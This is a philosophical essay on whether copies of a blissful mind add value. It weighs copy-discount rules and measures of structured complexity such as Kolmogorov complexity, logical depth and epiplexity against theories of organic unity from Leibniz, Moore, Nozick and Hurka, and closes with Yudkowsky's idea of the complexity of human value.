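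Duplication also poses a problem for utilitarians. If infinitely many minds already enjoy a certain pleasure, adding one more leaves the number infinite. Someone who judges the universe by its total pleasure therefore can't improve it, even by creating a new experience. She would have to judge her actions by how much pleasure they add instead.

### Slicing a mind in half

Another reason to ignore copies is that we may not be able to count them. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies view", on which the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and so can't matter. For example, we could count a computer with very thick wires as one computer or as several thin ones running side by side.

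Bostrom imagines sliding a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component of a computer that runs a conscious mind. The current flows as before, but there are now two complete computers. He thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because only then could the two halves respond differently if they received different inputs. Merely imagining a line down the middle of each wire would not create a second mind.

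Bostrom concludes that a computer can have a fraction of an experience if its insulation leaks or its components work only by luck. It might have 0.85 of a pain that feels just like a whole one. He means that there is less pain in the same way that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do.

On this view, an engineer making hedonium could double the pleasure in a machine by slicing its wires in half, and double it again by slicing the halves, until they were too thin to work. Some people will take this odd result as a reason to ignore copies after all. But the post on copying points out that ignoring copies may conflict with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. In the post's deliberately simplified picture, one outcome is twice as likely as another because twice as many copies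 of you see it, so someone who ignored the number of copies would have no reason to care more about the more likely outcome.

### If each copy is worth half the one before

A person can agree that two identical happy minds have two experiences and still think that the second makes the world only slightly better. Suppose that the first mind is worth 1 and each further copy is worth half the one before. Then $n$ copies are worth

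$$1+\frac12+\frac14+\dots+\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}=2-\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$$

However large $n$ is, the total stays below 2, so a million copies are worth less than two.

In the earlier example, a civilisation could make 1,000,000 bliss units worth 5 each, or 10,000 human-like lives worth 10 each. If the bliss units are identical, they are now worth slightly less than 10 in total, which is less than a single human-like life. If the human-like lives all differ, they are still worth 100,000, so the civilisation should create them instead.

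Repeated copies can add little value even if the value of each copy falls more slowly than by half each time. If the second copy were worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter as much and so on, the total would have no upper limit, but a million copies would together be worth only about 14 times as much as the first.

By Bramble's rule, each of the million minds gains something, because each feels its bliss for the first time. (Bramble is tempted to think that two people whose lives felt exactly alike from birth to death would be one person, in which case there may be only one beneficiary.) The halving rule, by contrast, concerns the value of the world, not the well-being of anyone in it. The second mind is as happy as the first, and it makes no sense to ask which of them is worth half. A hedonist about well-being can therefore accept the halving rule,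 but a total hedonistic utilitarian can't.

A library gains little from a second copy of the same novel, as a defender might point out, but each of the minds enjoys its own existence, which a novel cannot do. Copies can also be useful as insurance, since a mind that runs on two planets will survive the loss of one, but that would justify a few copies rather than a million.

### Copies of a torture victim

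The halving rule looks much worse when it covers pain. If each further victim adds half as much badness as the one before, torturing a million identical people is less than twice as bad as torturing one. Suppose that a guard finds twenty-one identical victims and can release only one of them. By the rule, this achieves

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of what he would achieve by releasing a lone victim. If the key were stiff, it might hardly be worth his trouble. Yet the person he frees would be in exactly as much agony as a lone victim.

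Some people accept that exact copies don't count separately, even when they are being tortured. They regard two synchronised minds as one individual in two places, and think the second adds nothing except a risk that the two will diverge. Real victims probably would diverge, because small accidents would soon give them different thoughts. But on this view, a draught in one cell could make the torture nearly twice as bad as it had been a minute earlier, just by making the two minds differ, though neither victim was suffering any more.

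The obvious repair, discounting repeated pleasure but counting every pain in full, has trouble with lives that contain both. Suppose that a wonderful life has 10 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, and that the pleasure counts half as much with each exact copy. The first life adds 9 units of value, and the following copies add 4, 1.5 and 0.25. The next copy adds 0.625 of pleasure and a full unit of pain, so it makes the world worse. A million of these lives would count as a catastrophe, with a total value of about −999,980, even though everyone living one would be very glad to be alive.

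One could instead discount only lives that are good overall and count bad lives in full. The mixed lives then cause no trouble by themselves. But a million copies of a life worth 10 are still worth less than 20 in total. Twenty-one lives worth −1 each would therefore outweigh them, a conclusion few people who had met the million would accept.

The asymmetry also needs a justification, and a familiar reason for thinking it worse to create misery than not to create happiness doesn't provide one. The reason is that a tortured copy has a complaint against whoever made her, whereas if a happy copy is never made, nobody exists to have a complaint. This applies to the first happy mind as much as to the hundredth, so it can't explain why the first counts in full and later copies hardly count.

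Another idea is to count all pleasure and pain in full and add a bonus for variety. This has a clear rationale, since variety is good and more victims are bad. Every torture victim then matters as much as the first, but so does every copy of a bliss unit. In the example, the bliss units would again be worth 5,000,000, so the variety bonus for the human-like lives would have to exceed 4,900,000 to make them the better choice. A moderate bonus wouldn't prevent tiling. To prevent it without giving less weight to repeated torture, we probably have to say that happy copies in particular lose their value, and none of these justifications explains why they should.

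### A million shades of blue

Even a successful discount for exact copies would be easy to evade. Suppose that the best tile is a butterfly's delight at a flower. The engineer could give each flower three petals and each petal one of a hundred shades of blue. That makes

$$100\times100\times100=1{,}000{,}000$$

different flowers. If every butterfly sees a different one, no two experiences are the same, and none loses any value. Suppose the extra colours raise the cost of a bliss unit by 1%. The civilisation can still make 990,099 of them, worth about 4,950,000 in all, compared with 100,000 for the human-like lives. The discount has changed the wallpaper and almost nothing else.

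Bramble faced a version of this problem when the philosopher Chris Heathwood suggested that Porky could visit new farms, try other animals and add drugs. Bramble replied that these would mostly be new ways of getting the same pleasure. A pleasure counts as new only if it is *pleasant* in a new way, so a slightly bluer petal wouldn't help. This restriction is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that a new café or a fresh topic of conversation can be enough to make the familiar pleasure of coffee new. He needs these small differences to count while the larger differences in Porky's case do not, and he gives no way to measure either.

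One could discount minds according to how similar they are, and give full value only to those that differ by at least some minimum. The engineer would then make each mind differ by exactly that minimum. Raising it would force her to build more interesting minds, but would also risk discounting the lives of ordinary people. Two farmers in neighbouring villages may have very similar lives, and saving the second is surely as important as saving the first. So the minimum has to be low enough for any two human beings to pass, and the engineer can look for the minds that pass it using the fewest resources.

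She is unlikely to run out of different minds to create. A mind with only 300 independent yes-or-no features could take about $2\times10^{90}$ forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Unless most of those features make no real difference to what the mind is like, she could fill every galaxy with minds without repeating one.

The critic who defended boredom set a stricter test, which required a new experience to teach you something. A butterfly would fail it, because it learns little from seeing a slightly different blue. But the engineer could make a mind that delights in reading random digits for ever. It could never predict the next digit, so it would learn something from each one, as much in its millionth year as in its first. Most people would still find this as monotonous as the flower.

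## What would it mean to use resources to increase local complexity?

The engineer can get round a discount for repetition because the discount still values each mind separately and then adds up the results. One could instead ask how complex the whole arrangement is. Dmytry, a LessWrong user, suggests something like this in *Complexity based moral values*. He thinks much of common-sense morality rests on a vague notion of complexity. Happiness seems worth pursuing when it comes from rich stimuli that pass through complicated circuits in the head, but not when it comes from a wire, a resistor and a battery. The "simplicity, banality" of literal wireheading revolts him, and he objects much less to hallucinogens.

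Dmytry also thinks that complexity explains why people resist adding up harm across individuals. The complexity of a group of things is close to the sum of its parts when they have little in common, but hardly more than that of a single part when they are nearly alike. He notices that our moral intuitions also stop behaving like a sum when things are nearly alike, as with exact duplicates of people who diverged only a few minutes ago. He applies this to the question of whether torturing one person is worse than putting a speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Enough specks outweigh the torture if we add up the harm, but they needn't if we measure complexity, because each extra speck is almost the same as the last.

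Dmytry calls this a very rough idea. One commenter replied that the idea occurs to many clever people but hasn't led to a formal definition of complexity that explains what we value. Mathematicians and physicists have proposed several definitions for other purposes. We can test these against the intuition, but that wouldn't settle whether complexity would be good.

### The length of the shortest program

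Algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object:

$$K(x)=\min\{\ell(p): U(p)=x\}$$

Here $x$ is the object written as a string of symbols, $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $U(p)$ is what a standard computer $U$ prints when it runs $p$. Switching programming languages changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can begin with a translator from one language to the other, and this difference hardly matters for a long string.

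A program that prints an object can print it again with one more instruction, so copies add almost nothing. To print $n$ copies, the program also needs to contain the number $n$, which gives

$$K(n\text{ copies of }x)\;\le\;K(x)+2\log_2 n+c$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Suppose that a mind takes a trillion bits to describe. A million copies of it then take at most about 40 bits more, plus the constant. Under the halving rule in the previous section, the second copy still had half the value of the first. If value were algorithmic complexity, it would have practically none.

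For two objects that may differ, the complexity of the pair is roughly

$$K(x,y)\approx K(x)+K(y\mid x)$$

where $K(y\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when it receives $x$ as input. If $y$ is a copy of $x$, this is close to zero. If they have nothing in common, it is close to $K(y)$, and the complexities add. Two farmers in neighbouring villages would be in between, since they share a language and a way of life but not their memories.

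The engineer's million flowers also add little complexity by this measure, although each butterfly sees a different one. A program can describe one butterfly and one flower, then go through every combination of a hundred shades on three petals, so it is hardly longer than a program for one butterfly. However, the engineer could choose each flower at random. Picking one of a million flowers takes about 20 bits, so a million random choices would add about 20 million bits of complexity without making the butterflies' lives any richer.

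Three strings of a million letters show what has gone wrong:

- **Repetition.** The letter "a" a million times. A program of one short line prints it.
- **Noise.** A million letters drawn at random from an alphabet of 26. Each takes $\log_2 26\approx 4.7$ bits, and almost every such string has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program has to contain all 4.7 million bits.
- **Books.** A small library, with the spaces and punctuation removed. English has many patterns, such as the "u" that nearly always follows a "q", so the program can be shorter than the one for noise, but it is far longer than the one for repetition.

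Noise therefore has the highest algorithmic complexity, and someone who wanted to maximise it would shuffle the letters of the library. A commenter told Dmytry that pursuing complexity at face value would mean pursuing entropy, or disorder. Dmytry agreed, and said that heating a person to the highest attainable temperature or throwing them into a black hole would maximise entropy. He means structured complexity, which is low for both repetition and noise and high for some patterns in between.

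### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed measuring how much work it takes to produce an object from a short description. In *Complexity in the Universe* (1994), he treats the programs that could print an object as possible explanations of how it arose, with the shortest ones the most plausible. An object has great logical depth if all the plausible programs take a long time to run. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain except as the result of a long evolution.

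Bennett's later blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives the exact definition. An object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than $d$ steps is at least $s$ bits longer than it needs to be. Anyone who claims that such an object arose quickly must therefore accept at least $s$ bits' worth of coincidence.

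Repetition and noise are both shallow by this measure. A short loop prints the "a"s quickly, and a program that contains the random letters only has to copy them out. The library is presumably deep, because any short program that prints it first has to generate a language and authors.

Copying makes very little difference to depth. In Bennett's example, somebody adds one bacterium to a bottle of sterile nutrient, which soon fills with bacteria. He thinks the bottleful is only slightly more complex than one bacterium, though one bacterium is much more complex than none. He wants any good measure of complexity to obey a "slow growth law", under which a quick process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one except by an unlikely accident. Adding random digits to a string barely changes its depth either, so the engineer adds little depth by choosing the flowers at random.

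But a long and pointless computation can also produce a deep object. Bennett gives a recipe that runs every possible computation for an enormous number of steps, then prints the first string that those computations are very unlikely to produce. The result is a provably deep but meaningless string of digits. The second million digits of pi may be another example, though nobody has proved that no short program can compute them quickly.

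Worthless objects can also be deep because of where they came from. Bennett once picked up the pull-tab of a beer can outside his hotel. He thought it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer, because it was so implausible without a civilisation to make it. Asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he said the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". If depth were what mattered in a galaxy, there would be little reason to build a city in a place that already contained a piece of litter.

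Hedonium could have great logical depth. If pleasure has a short, exact definition, a short program could search every possible arrangement of a lump of matter and print the one with the most pleasure per unit of resources. The search would take an immense time, and there may be no quick way to find the answer. If there isn't, the best arrangement would be one of the deepest objects possible. Someone who values logical depth would have a reason not to make a million copies of it, but no reason to object to making the first.

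### Effective complexity

Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2003) divide the description of an object into its regularities and its random or incidental features. The object's effective complexity is the length of a highly compressed description of the regularities alone.

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, make this precise by imagining a scientist who wants a theory to explain a string $x$. A theory $E$ gives a probability to every possible string. It has a length, $K(E)$, and an entropy, $H(E)$, which measures how much it leaves to chance. Their sum is the total information:

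$$\Sigma(E)=K(E)+H(E)$$

A good theory makes $x$ a typical result and has a total close to $K(x)$, roughly the lowest possible total. There are usually many good theories, and the effective complexity of $x$ is the length of the shortest one.

A good theory of the repeated letter is "every letter is an a", which is short and leaves nothing to chance. A good theory of noise is "any million letters, all equally likely". This leaves 4.7 million bits to chance, but the theory is just as short, so noise has low effective complexity too. A theory of the library would seem to need spelling, grammar and a great many facts about people, which would make it long, but a theory of a million copies of the library would be hardly any longer.

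But the measure shares a problem with a closely related one called sophistication. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) points out that any short program that makes random choices as it runs will almost certainly print something with low sophistication, because "a typical result of this program" is a short and adequate theory of the output. If the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe are simple, a library or a rainforest might be a typical result of running those laws with a particular series of accidents. The library's shortest theory would then be "run physics and look here", and everything written in its books would count as accident, so the books could score almost as low as random noise.

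Ay and colleagues note that Gell-Mann and Lloyd allow extra constraints on which theories are acceptable. A constraint could exclude the theory "run physics", but somebody would have to choose that constraint, and the choice would largely determine what counts as complex.

### Half-mixed coffee

Aaronson and colleagues tried a more practical approach. Their "coffee automaton" simulates cream mixing into coffee on a square grid, where each cell holds one particle of cream or coffee. The cream starts in the top half and the coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program picks two neighbouring cells with different contents and swaps them.

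They measured the grid at many moments. To estimate its disorder, they compressed an exact picture of it with gzip, a common file-compression program, and recorded the size of the result. To estimate its complexity, they blurred the picture before compressing it, which removed random detail and left large shapes. They did this by giving each cell the average value of the cells around it, then sorting the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed.

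Disorder rose throughout the simulation, while complexity rose and then fell. The separate layers of coffee and cream at the start are easy to describe, and so is the uniform pale brown mixture at the end, but the tendrils of cream that form during mixing are not. Peak complexity increased roughly in proportion to the width of the simulated cup.

Blurring can also make a simple system look complex. In another version of the simulation, the cream particles ignored one another and any number could share a cell. Its complexity also seemed to rise and fall, but a calculation shows that it is always simple, because anybody who knows the size of the cup and the time can work out the shade of every row. The apparent complexity came from cells that were near the border between two categories and flipped between them by chance. When Aaronson and colleagues corrected for this, the rise disappeared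 in that version but remained in the original one. They have not proved that the original becomes complex, because the size of a compressed file is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

This measure fails on printed text, because a blur that suits cream erases the writing. If you average over large enough patches, a page of a novel and a page of random letters both turn the same even grey, so both score as simple. Aaronson and colleagues argue that physics often provides a natural blur, because we see large features more easily than small ones and nearby things interact most. That is reasonable for liquids, but we have no similar basis for choosing how to blur a civilisation.

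### Why "local"?

Using resources to increase local complexity would mean building up structure in particular places while disorder increases elsewhere. Nobody can keep total entropy from rising. It doesn't fall in a closed system, which is why cream and coffee never unmix. The universe began as a smooth, hot plasma, and physicists expect it to end as a thin scatter of particles in about $10^{100}$ years, with planets and living things existing in between.

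Organisms constantly use resources to increase local complexity. Bennett describes a sealed aquarium under a lamp, where the light lets fish and plants grow, reproduce and protect themselves against decay. The tank gives off heat as it absorbs light, and the heat carries away more entropy than the light brings in. The fish and plants stay organised by making their surroundings more disordered.

A region can have low entropy without being complex, as a block of hedonium would. Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, measures the disorder of a single physical state by the length of the shortest program that can reproduce it to a given resolution. A block of identical bliss units has a very short description for its size, so it is highly ordered, and it would keep its order as the fish do, by giving off heat. Bennett uses crystals, which are also ordered, to show that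 order isn't complexity. The energy available to do work doesn't measure complexity either, since a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body.

"Local" could also mean that we measure each place separately and add up the results. Suppose there are 1,000 planets, each with a structured complexity of 100. The total is 100,000 whether the planets are identical or all different. This makes value separable, so tiling is again the best plan, now with copies of the most complex planet. To object to tiling, Dmytry has to measure the planets together, so that 1,000 identical planets have a complexity of little more than 100, while 1,000 planets with nothing in common have nearly 100,000.

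Measuring the complexity of everything together is a problem if the universe is big enough. A very short program can print every possible string of a million letters, so the full set of strings is simpler than almost any one string in it. Similarly, if the universe is infinite and every possible planet exists somewhere in it, nothing we built would make the whole more complex. One compromise is to choose a region that we can affect, and count for each part of it only what the other parts don't already contain. But the result would then depend heavily on where we drew the border, because a planet would count for almost nothing if its twin were just inside the border, even though it would count in full if the twin were just outside.

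### The block or the bliss?

Dmytry objects both to the simplicity of wireheaded pleasure and to repetition, and either objection can hold without the other. An electrode is a simple device, but the brain around it keeps all its memories and is as intricate as before. If we measure the brain, the person with the electrode is about as complex as anyone else. Only the cause of her pleasure, or perhaps the experience itself, has become simple.

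The same uncertainty applies to hedonium. Nobody knows how complicated a mind has to be to feel bliss. If a few lines of code were enough, a single bliss unit would be simple on most of these measures. But bliss may require a sense of time, a body or an image of one, and some awareness of oneself. Suppose that the smallest blissful mind has ten billion bits of structure. That is about two thousand times as much as the library could contain, even if every letter in it were unpredictable. Someone who wanted more structured complexity would then have good reason to welcome the first bliss unit, and would object only to the million copies that followed. She might also welcome a collection with one of every kind of blissful mind.

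She also has to decide whether to measure the complexity of the mind's machinery or of its experience. A monk absorbed in a single feeling has a complicated brain but, it seems, a simple experience. All of these measures apply to strings, so we can use them on physical states that we can write down as strings. Nobody knows how to write down a quale, so if the intuition is about experience, we can't yet apply any of the measures to experience directly.

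### The best fit

Effective complexity ran into trouble because it allowed theories that nobody could use. For example, no reader could predict the next word of a novel by simulating the universe from the Big Bang. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure called epiplexity for observers with limited computing power. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that such an observer can learn from some data. More exactly, it is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data, among models that run within a time limit.

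A rough way to estimate it is to train a neural network to predict the data and plot its error as it learns. The area between the curve and the final error shows how much it has learned. Here is how this might go for the three strings, with invented figures for the network's progress:

- On repetition, the error falls steadily from 4.7 bits per letter to zero within the first 100 letters. The area is $\tfrac12\times100\times4.7=235$ bits.
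- On noise, the error is 4.7 bits at the start and 4.7 bits at the end. The area is zero.
- On books, the error falls steadily from 4.7 to 1.7 bits over the whole million letters. The area is $\tfrac12\times1{,}000{,}000\times3=1{,}500{,}000$ bits.

Finzi and colleagues describe the same pattern in other kinds of data. A network can learn little from repetitive code and plain colour gradients, or from randomly generated passwords and pictures with shuffled pixels. It can learn much more from working algorithms and photographs of animals. Epiplexity can also be high where the underlying rules are simple. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, but it produces recognisable objects that move and collide. An observer who can't calculate every cell can predict the grid better by learning how these objects behave. So a library can count as complex even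 if the laws of physics are simple.

The measures treat the three strings as follows:

| Measure | Repetition | Noise | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic complexity | lowest | highest | in between |
| Logical depth | low | low | probably high |
| Effective complexity, unlimited computing | low | low | possibly low |
| Size after blurring and compression | low | low | low |
| Epiplexity | low | low | high |

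Epiplexity fits Dmytry's intuition best. It is low for both repetition and noise, and a pointless computation doesn't score highly merely for being long. The engineer can't raise it much with random petals, or with a mind that reads random digits forever, because neither contains a pattern to learn. Dmytry suggested in the comments that what matters may be the size of the representation in our heads, where we store noise simply as "random data".

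The drawback is that complexity now depends on who is looking. The output of a good random-number program looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the number that started it, although the program is short. Dmytry mentions an encrypted copy of Shakespeare, which we couldn't tell from noise but would call complex once somebody told us what it was. If a computer ran a whole simulated city in encrypted form, an outside observer would find nothing to learn, even if the inhabitants' lives were as rich as any others. Two observers with different abilities could also disagree about which of two galaxies was more complex, and the definition gives no way to choose between their answers. It also doesn't require anyone to be conscious, so a planet covered in unread books could score as highly as one with people reading them.

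Anyone can compute the size of a blurred and compressed picture, but no computer can work out algorithmic complexity, logical depth or effective complexity in general. To find the shortest program for a string, you would have to try every shorter one, and no method can always tell which of these will eventually stop. You can show that a string is simpler than it looks by finding a short program for it, but you usually can't show that no shorter program exists. Gzip would treat the digits of pi as noise, though a short program can generate them. Logical depth has a similar limit, since you can prove with enormous effort that an object is deep, but you can't prove that it is shallow. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), a review of complexity measures, lists logical depth as difficult to approximate. According to Aaronson and colleagues, sophistication is harder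 to approximate than algorithmic complexity, because you have to search at once for the best theory and the best way to pick out the object within it. They find it even less clear how to estimate logical depth in practice. Epiplexity is easier to estimate, but the estimate depends on the network and how you train it.

A civilisation can prove that a million copies of a bliss unit are hardly more complex than one by writing a short program that copies the unit a million times. But it would have no general way to check whether it had filled a galaxy with as much structured complexity as possible.

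## Why would greater complexity be better?

A good measure of structured complexity would help a civilisation make more of it, but wouldn't give anyone a reason to want more. Philosophers proposed reasons long before anybody measured complexity in bits. In *Monadology*, Leibniz equated perfection with "as much variety as possible, but with the greatest order possible". He compared the universe to a city that looks different from every direction. Countless simple substances, he thought, each reflect the same universe from their own point of view, so the world is endlessly varied without being disorderly.

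Leibniz applied a rule of economy to the world in *The Ultimate Origin of Things*. Someone building on a small plot should put up the most pleasing house she can, with as many rooms as the site will take. The world's capacity is also limited, and Leibniz thought the best use of it was to fit in as many kinds of thing as possible.

A person deciding what to do with a galaxy could follow the same rule. Like the hedonist, she would try to get the most out of a limited space, but count kinds of thing instead of units of pleasure. Leibniz's standard excludes repetition, which has no variety, and noise, which has no order, so it fits the intuition that Dmytry described. But his reason for calling variety good is weak. He held that perfection is the amount of "essence" in something, or roughly how much there is to it. A more varied world is then more perfect almost by definition, whether or not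 anyone in it benefits.

His city also suggests another way to meet the standard, which is as easy as giving the petals different shades of blue. An engineer could arrange a million delighted butterflies around one flower so that each has a slightly different view.

### When a whole differs from the sum of its parts

People who dislike tiling can draw a more useful argument from G. E. Moore, who warned that we must not assume the value of a whole to be the same as the sum of the values of its parts (quoted in Heathwood 2013, *Organic Unities*). Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and that merely being conscious has little value too, but that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, far more than the two parts added together. If Moore's principle applies to galaxies, value isn't separable, and the argument for tiling fails.

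Some philosophers have applied the principle to variety within a life. They think a varied life is better than one with the same number of equally good days that are all alike. Heathwood notes that critics explain this preference by the fact that variety prevents boredom. Someone who still prefers the varied life when nobody would be bored must either value variety for itself or have carried over a preference from ordinary life, where variety is useful.

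We can't tell from Moore's principle which combinations are better than their parts, and some are worse. If a man enjoys watching somebody suffer, most people think his pleasure makes the situation worse, even though the pleasure would be good by itself. Adding the pleasure makes the whole more complex but less valuable. A defender of complexity therefore needs a further argument that diverse wholes are among those that are better than their parts.

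It may also be possible to keep simple addition. Heathwood describes a proposal that the bare state of being pleased is too incomplete to have any value, and only being pleased *by some particular thing* is good or bad. On this view, the sadist's pleasure has no positive value to add. This works fairly well for sadism, but it's harder to apply to a monotonous life, because a description of one day, however detailed, need not mention that the next day will be exactly the same.

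Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, distinguishes two ways to understand Moore's principle. Either the parts keep their value and the whole has some extra value, positive or negative, or the parts themselves become better or worse when combined. Suppose that two identical bliss units would be worth 5 each separately but are worth 7.5 together. On the first reading, both units are still worth 5 and the monotony of the pair counts as −2.5, while on the other reading, one unit is worth only 2.5.

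Hurka points out that the totals can always be made to agree. But the two explanations have very different implications for pain. Suppose two identical torture victims would each count as −5 alone. Together they count as −7.5 if copies count for less, but −12.5 if monotony is a separate evil. So someone can object to repetition without saying that torturing a second copy matters less.

She does have to accept a huge penalty for monotony. Under the halving rule, a million identical bliss units were worth less than 10 in total. To match that, the penalty must cancel nearly all of their 5,000,000 units of value. If the same penalty applied to a million identical victims, their suffering would be about twice as bad as that of a million different ones, and a torturer could almost halve the evil by giving each victim a different nightmare. It is plausible that monotony is regrettable, but hard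 to believe that it is bad enough to justify such a large penalty.

### Nozick's organic unity

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a thing's intrinsic value depends largely on its organic unity, the degree to which diverse parts are unified into a whole. A million identical units of bliss would not have much value of this kind, because they have almost no diversity. The same is true of a million random letters, which have no unity.

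The blog post *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) reconstructs Nozick's case as an inference to the best explanation. People tend to admire paintings that unify many forms, colours and themes more than monotonous ones. They think Newton's theory better than Kepler's because it explains more kinds of facts at once. They also value human beings more than worms, and a human being unifies more kinds of cell and activity. He concluded that organic unity explains what these judgements have in common.

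Nozick's evidence was weak. According to the post, he cited writers who supported his view of art, science and biology, but didn't survey those fields or reply to writers who disagreed. The post's author thinks Nozick is probably right about scientific theories, but prefers films with simple plots that provoke a lot of thought. The author is also uneasy about applying the theory to people, because some people probably unify more diverse elements in their lives than others do, and it would be repugnant to conclude that they are worth more.

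Nozick never defined organic unity precisely, and thought it took different forms in different fields. He saw this as an advantage, because it explained why people value so many things while philosophers keep looking for one thing behind them all. But a concept this flexible is hard to test, because someone who loved a minimalist painting could probably find a subtle unity in it, and someone who hated a crowded one could say that its parts never came together.

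According to the post, it also seems intuitively clear that pleasure is good, whereas we accept the value of organic unity, if at all, only because it fits our other judgements. Nozick allowed that things other than organic unity, such as pleasure, might be good too. If so, hedonium could have considerable value despite lacking organic unity.

If Nozick is right, a wireheader could lose something important and never notice. He similarly thought that immoral people live less valuable lives whether or not they care: "Not all penalties are felt." He also argued that caring for valuable things is itself valuable because it unites us with them. A wireheader whose bliss isn't about anything would lack this connection. Ben Bramble's experience requirement implies that none of this can be bad *for her*, but it might still make her life a less valuable thing for the world to contain, which is closer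 to Nozick's claim.

Hegel and F. H. Bradley also held theories of this kind, but Hurka raises two difficulties for them. First, pain seems bad in itself, but a person in pain may be just as unified as anyone else. Pain often disrupts how someone functions, but that doesn't explain why the feeling is bad. Second, a person can unify her life around evil ends as well as good ones. Hurka therefore thinks a plausible theory will probably include several independent goods and evils.

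### Hospitals, rainforests and Mars

Complexity has a smaller role in Hurka's account of achievement. Someone achieves something when the world comes to match her goal, just as she knows something only if her belief matches the world. Hurka reports that writers on achievement often give the most value to goals that extend over long periods and many people, and that require meeting many smaller goals along the way. A woman who founds a hospital has to raise money, find land and recruit doctors, and each task involves others. A wireheader who wants more current only has to press a button. On this view, founding the hospital is the greater achievement, even if pressing the button feels better.

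Knowledge has a similar structure, because a physicist can use a general law to explain many particular facts. Hurka suggests that love may be so valuable partly because it combines these goods. It involves knowing another person thoroughly, pursuing long-term goals together and caring how the other person's life goes, as well as a lot of enjoyment.

In these examples, complexity makes something better only if it is already an achievement or a piece of knowledge. A woman who founds an imaginary hospital in the experience machine may complete as many tasks as she would in founding a real one, without achieving what she set out to do. A complex plan to hurt people can take as much skill and organisation as a plan to help them. Even among good goals, variety isn't obviously best. Hurka considers whether people should achieve a little of everything or excel at one thing, and finds both views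 plausible at first sight. If it can be best for a violinist to do little but play the violin, a defender of variety has to explain why a galaxy shouldn't specialise too.

Many environmentalists value richness even where nobody has goals, so they think a world with many species is better than one with few. Hurka notes that, on this view, saving a species could matter more the fewer similar species there are. Others care mainly about whole ecosystems, such as a rainforest whose plants and animals support one another. Hurka thinks we can see the value of an ecosystem as another case of diverse parts forming a unity.

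He gives two thought experiments in support of environmental values. In the first, you are the last human being and can set off a bomb that will destroy all remaining life after you are gone. Many people think this would be very wrong, although no human would be worse off. In the second, people can put living things on a barren planet such as Mars, without losing anything themselves, and let them evolve. Somebody who values life and variety for their own sake has a reason to do this.

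Neither case isolates richness. The bomb would kill animals that enjoy their lives, so a hedonist might also refuse to set it off. Life on Mars might eventually produce creatures that can feel pleasure or pain. A better test would be a case in which the last woman on Earth could destroy only orchids and ferns. Many people would probably still call this vandalism, but they may be judging her character, since only an unpleasant person would destroy a forest for no reason. If an asteroid destroyed the same plants and nobody ever knew, it would be less clear that anything bad had happened.

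Environmental ethics also supports conflicting policies for other planets. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some environmentalists might want to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature preserve. Whether to put plants on Mars depends on whether the goal is to have as much living variety as possible or to leave nature alone.

### Complex values without a love of complexity

Perhaps we value complex sources of happiness for reasons other than their complexity. Suppose engineers alter a woman's brain so that she feels joy whenever the number plates she passes satisfy a rule as complex as a national tax code. The cause of her joy might be as complex as the cause of anyone's joy in a symphony. Yet few people would think her joy was much better than a wireheader's. People want others to enjoy music, friendship or discovery, and these things happen to be complex.

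A good future may turn out to be complex even if adding complexity wouldn't make it better. Truth and consistency are related in a similar way. If all your beliefs are true, they will be consistent, but making your beliefs consistent doesn't make them true, since you might change a true belief to fit a false one.

Dmytry could answer that reading number plates takes much simpler processing than enjoying music. But the engineers can make the rule as demanding as he likes, and a more demanding rule doesn't seem to make her joy any better.

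The complexity of people's values also doesn't imply that people value complexity. Writers on artificial intelligence often discuss the complexity of human values because of what an AI would need to know. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky uses the phrase to mean that an AI would do the right thing without further human guidance only if we gave it a goal with high algorithmic complexity, which no short rule could express.

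Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, achievement, and "adventure and novelty". To show why a short rule would fail, he imagines somebody trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. The teacher objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the teacher's answers contains information that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

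Yudkowsky also argues that most long strings of symbols cannot be described much more briefly, so we should expect the same of our values. This is less convincing because our values come from evolution and culture, not a random draw from all possible strings, so they may contain patterns that allow a much shorter description. The variety of Frankena's list is better evidence, though a hedonist would say that everything on it apart from pleasure is valuable only as a means to it.

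Even if Yudkowsky is right that our values take a lot of information to describe, it doesn't follow that complexity is one of them. "Make as much structured complexity as possible" is the kind of short goal he warns against. One of his examples of a failed simplification is Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to improving the compression of what we sense, which means finding patterns that let us describe it more briefly. This is close to valuing epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer can learn. Someone who rejects hedonism because it reduces everything to pleasure should be just as suspicious of a theory that reduces everything to learnable structure.

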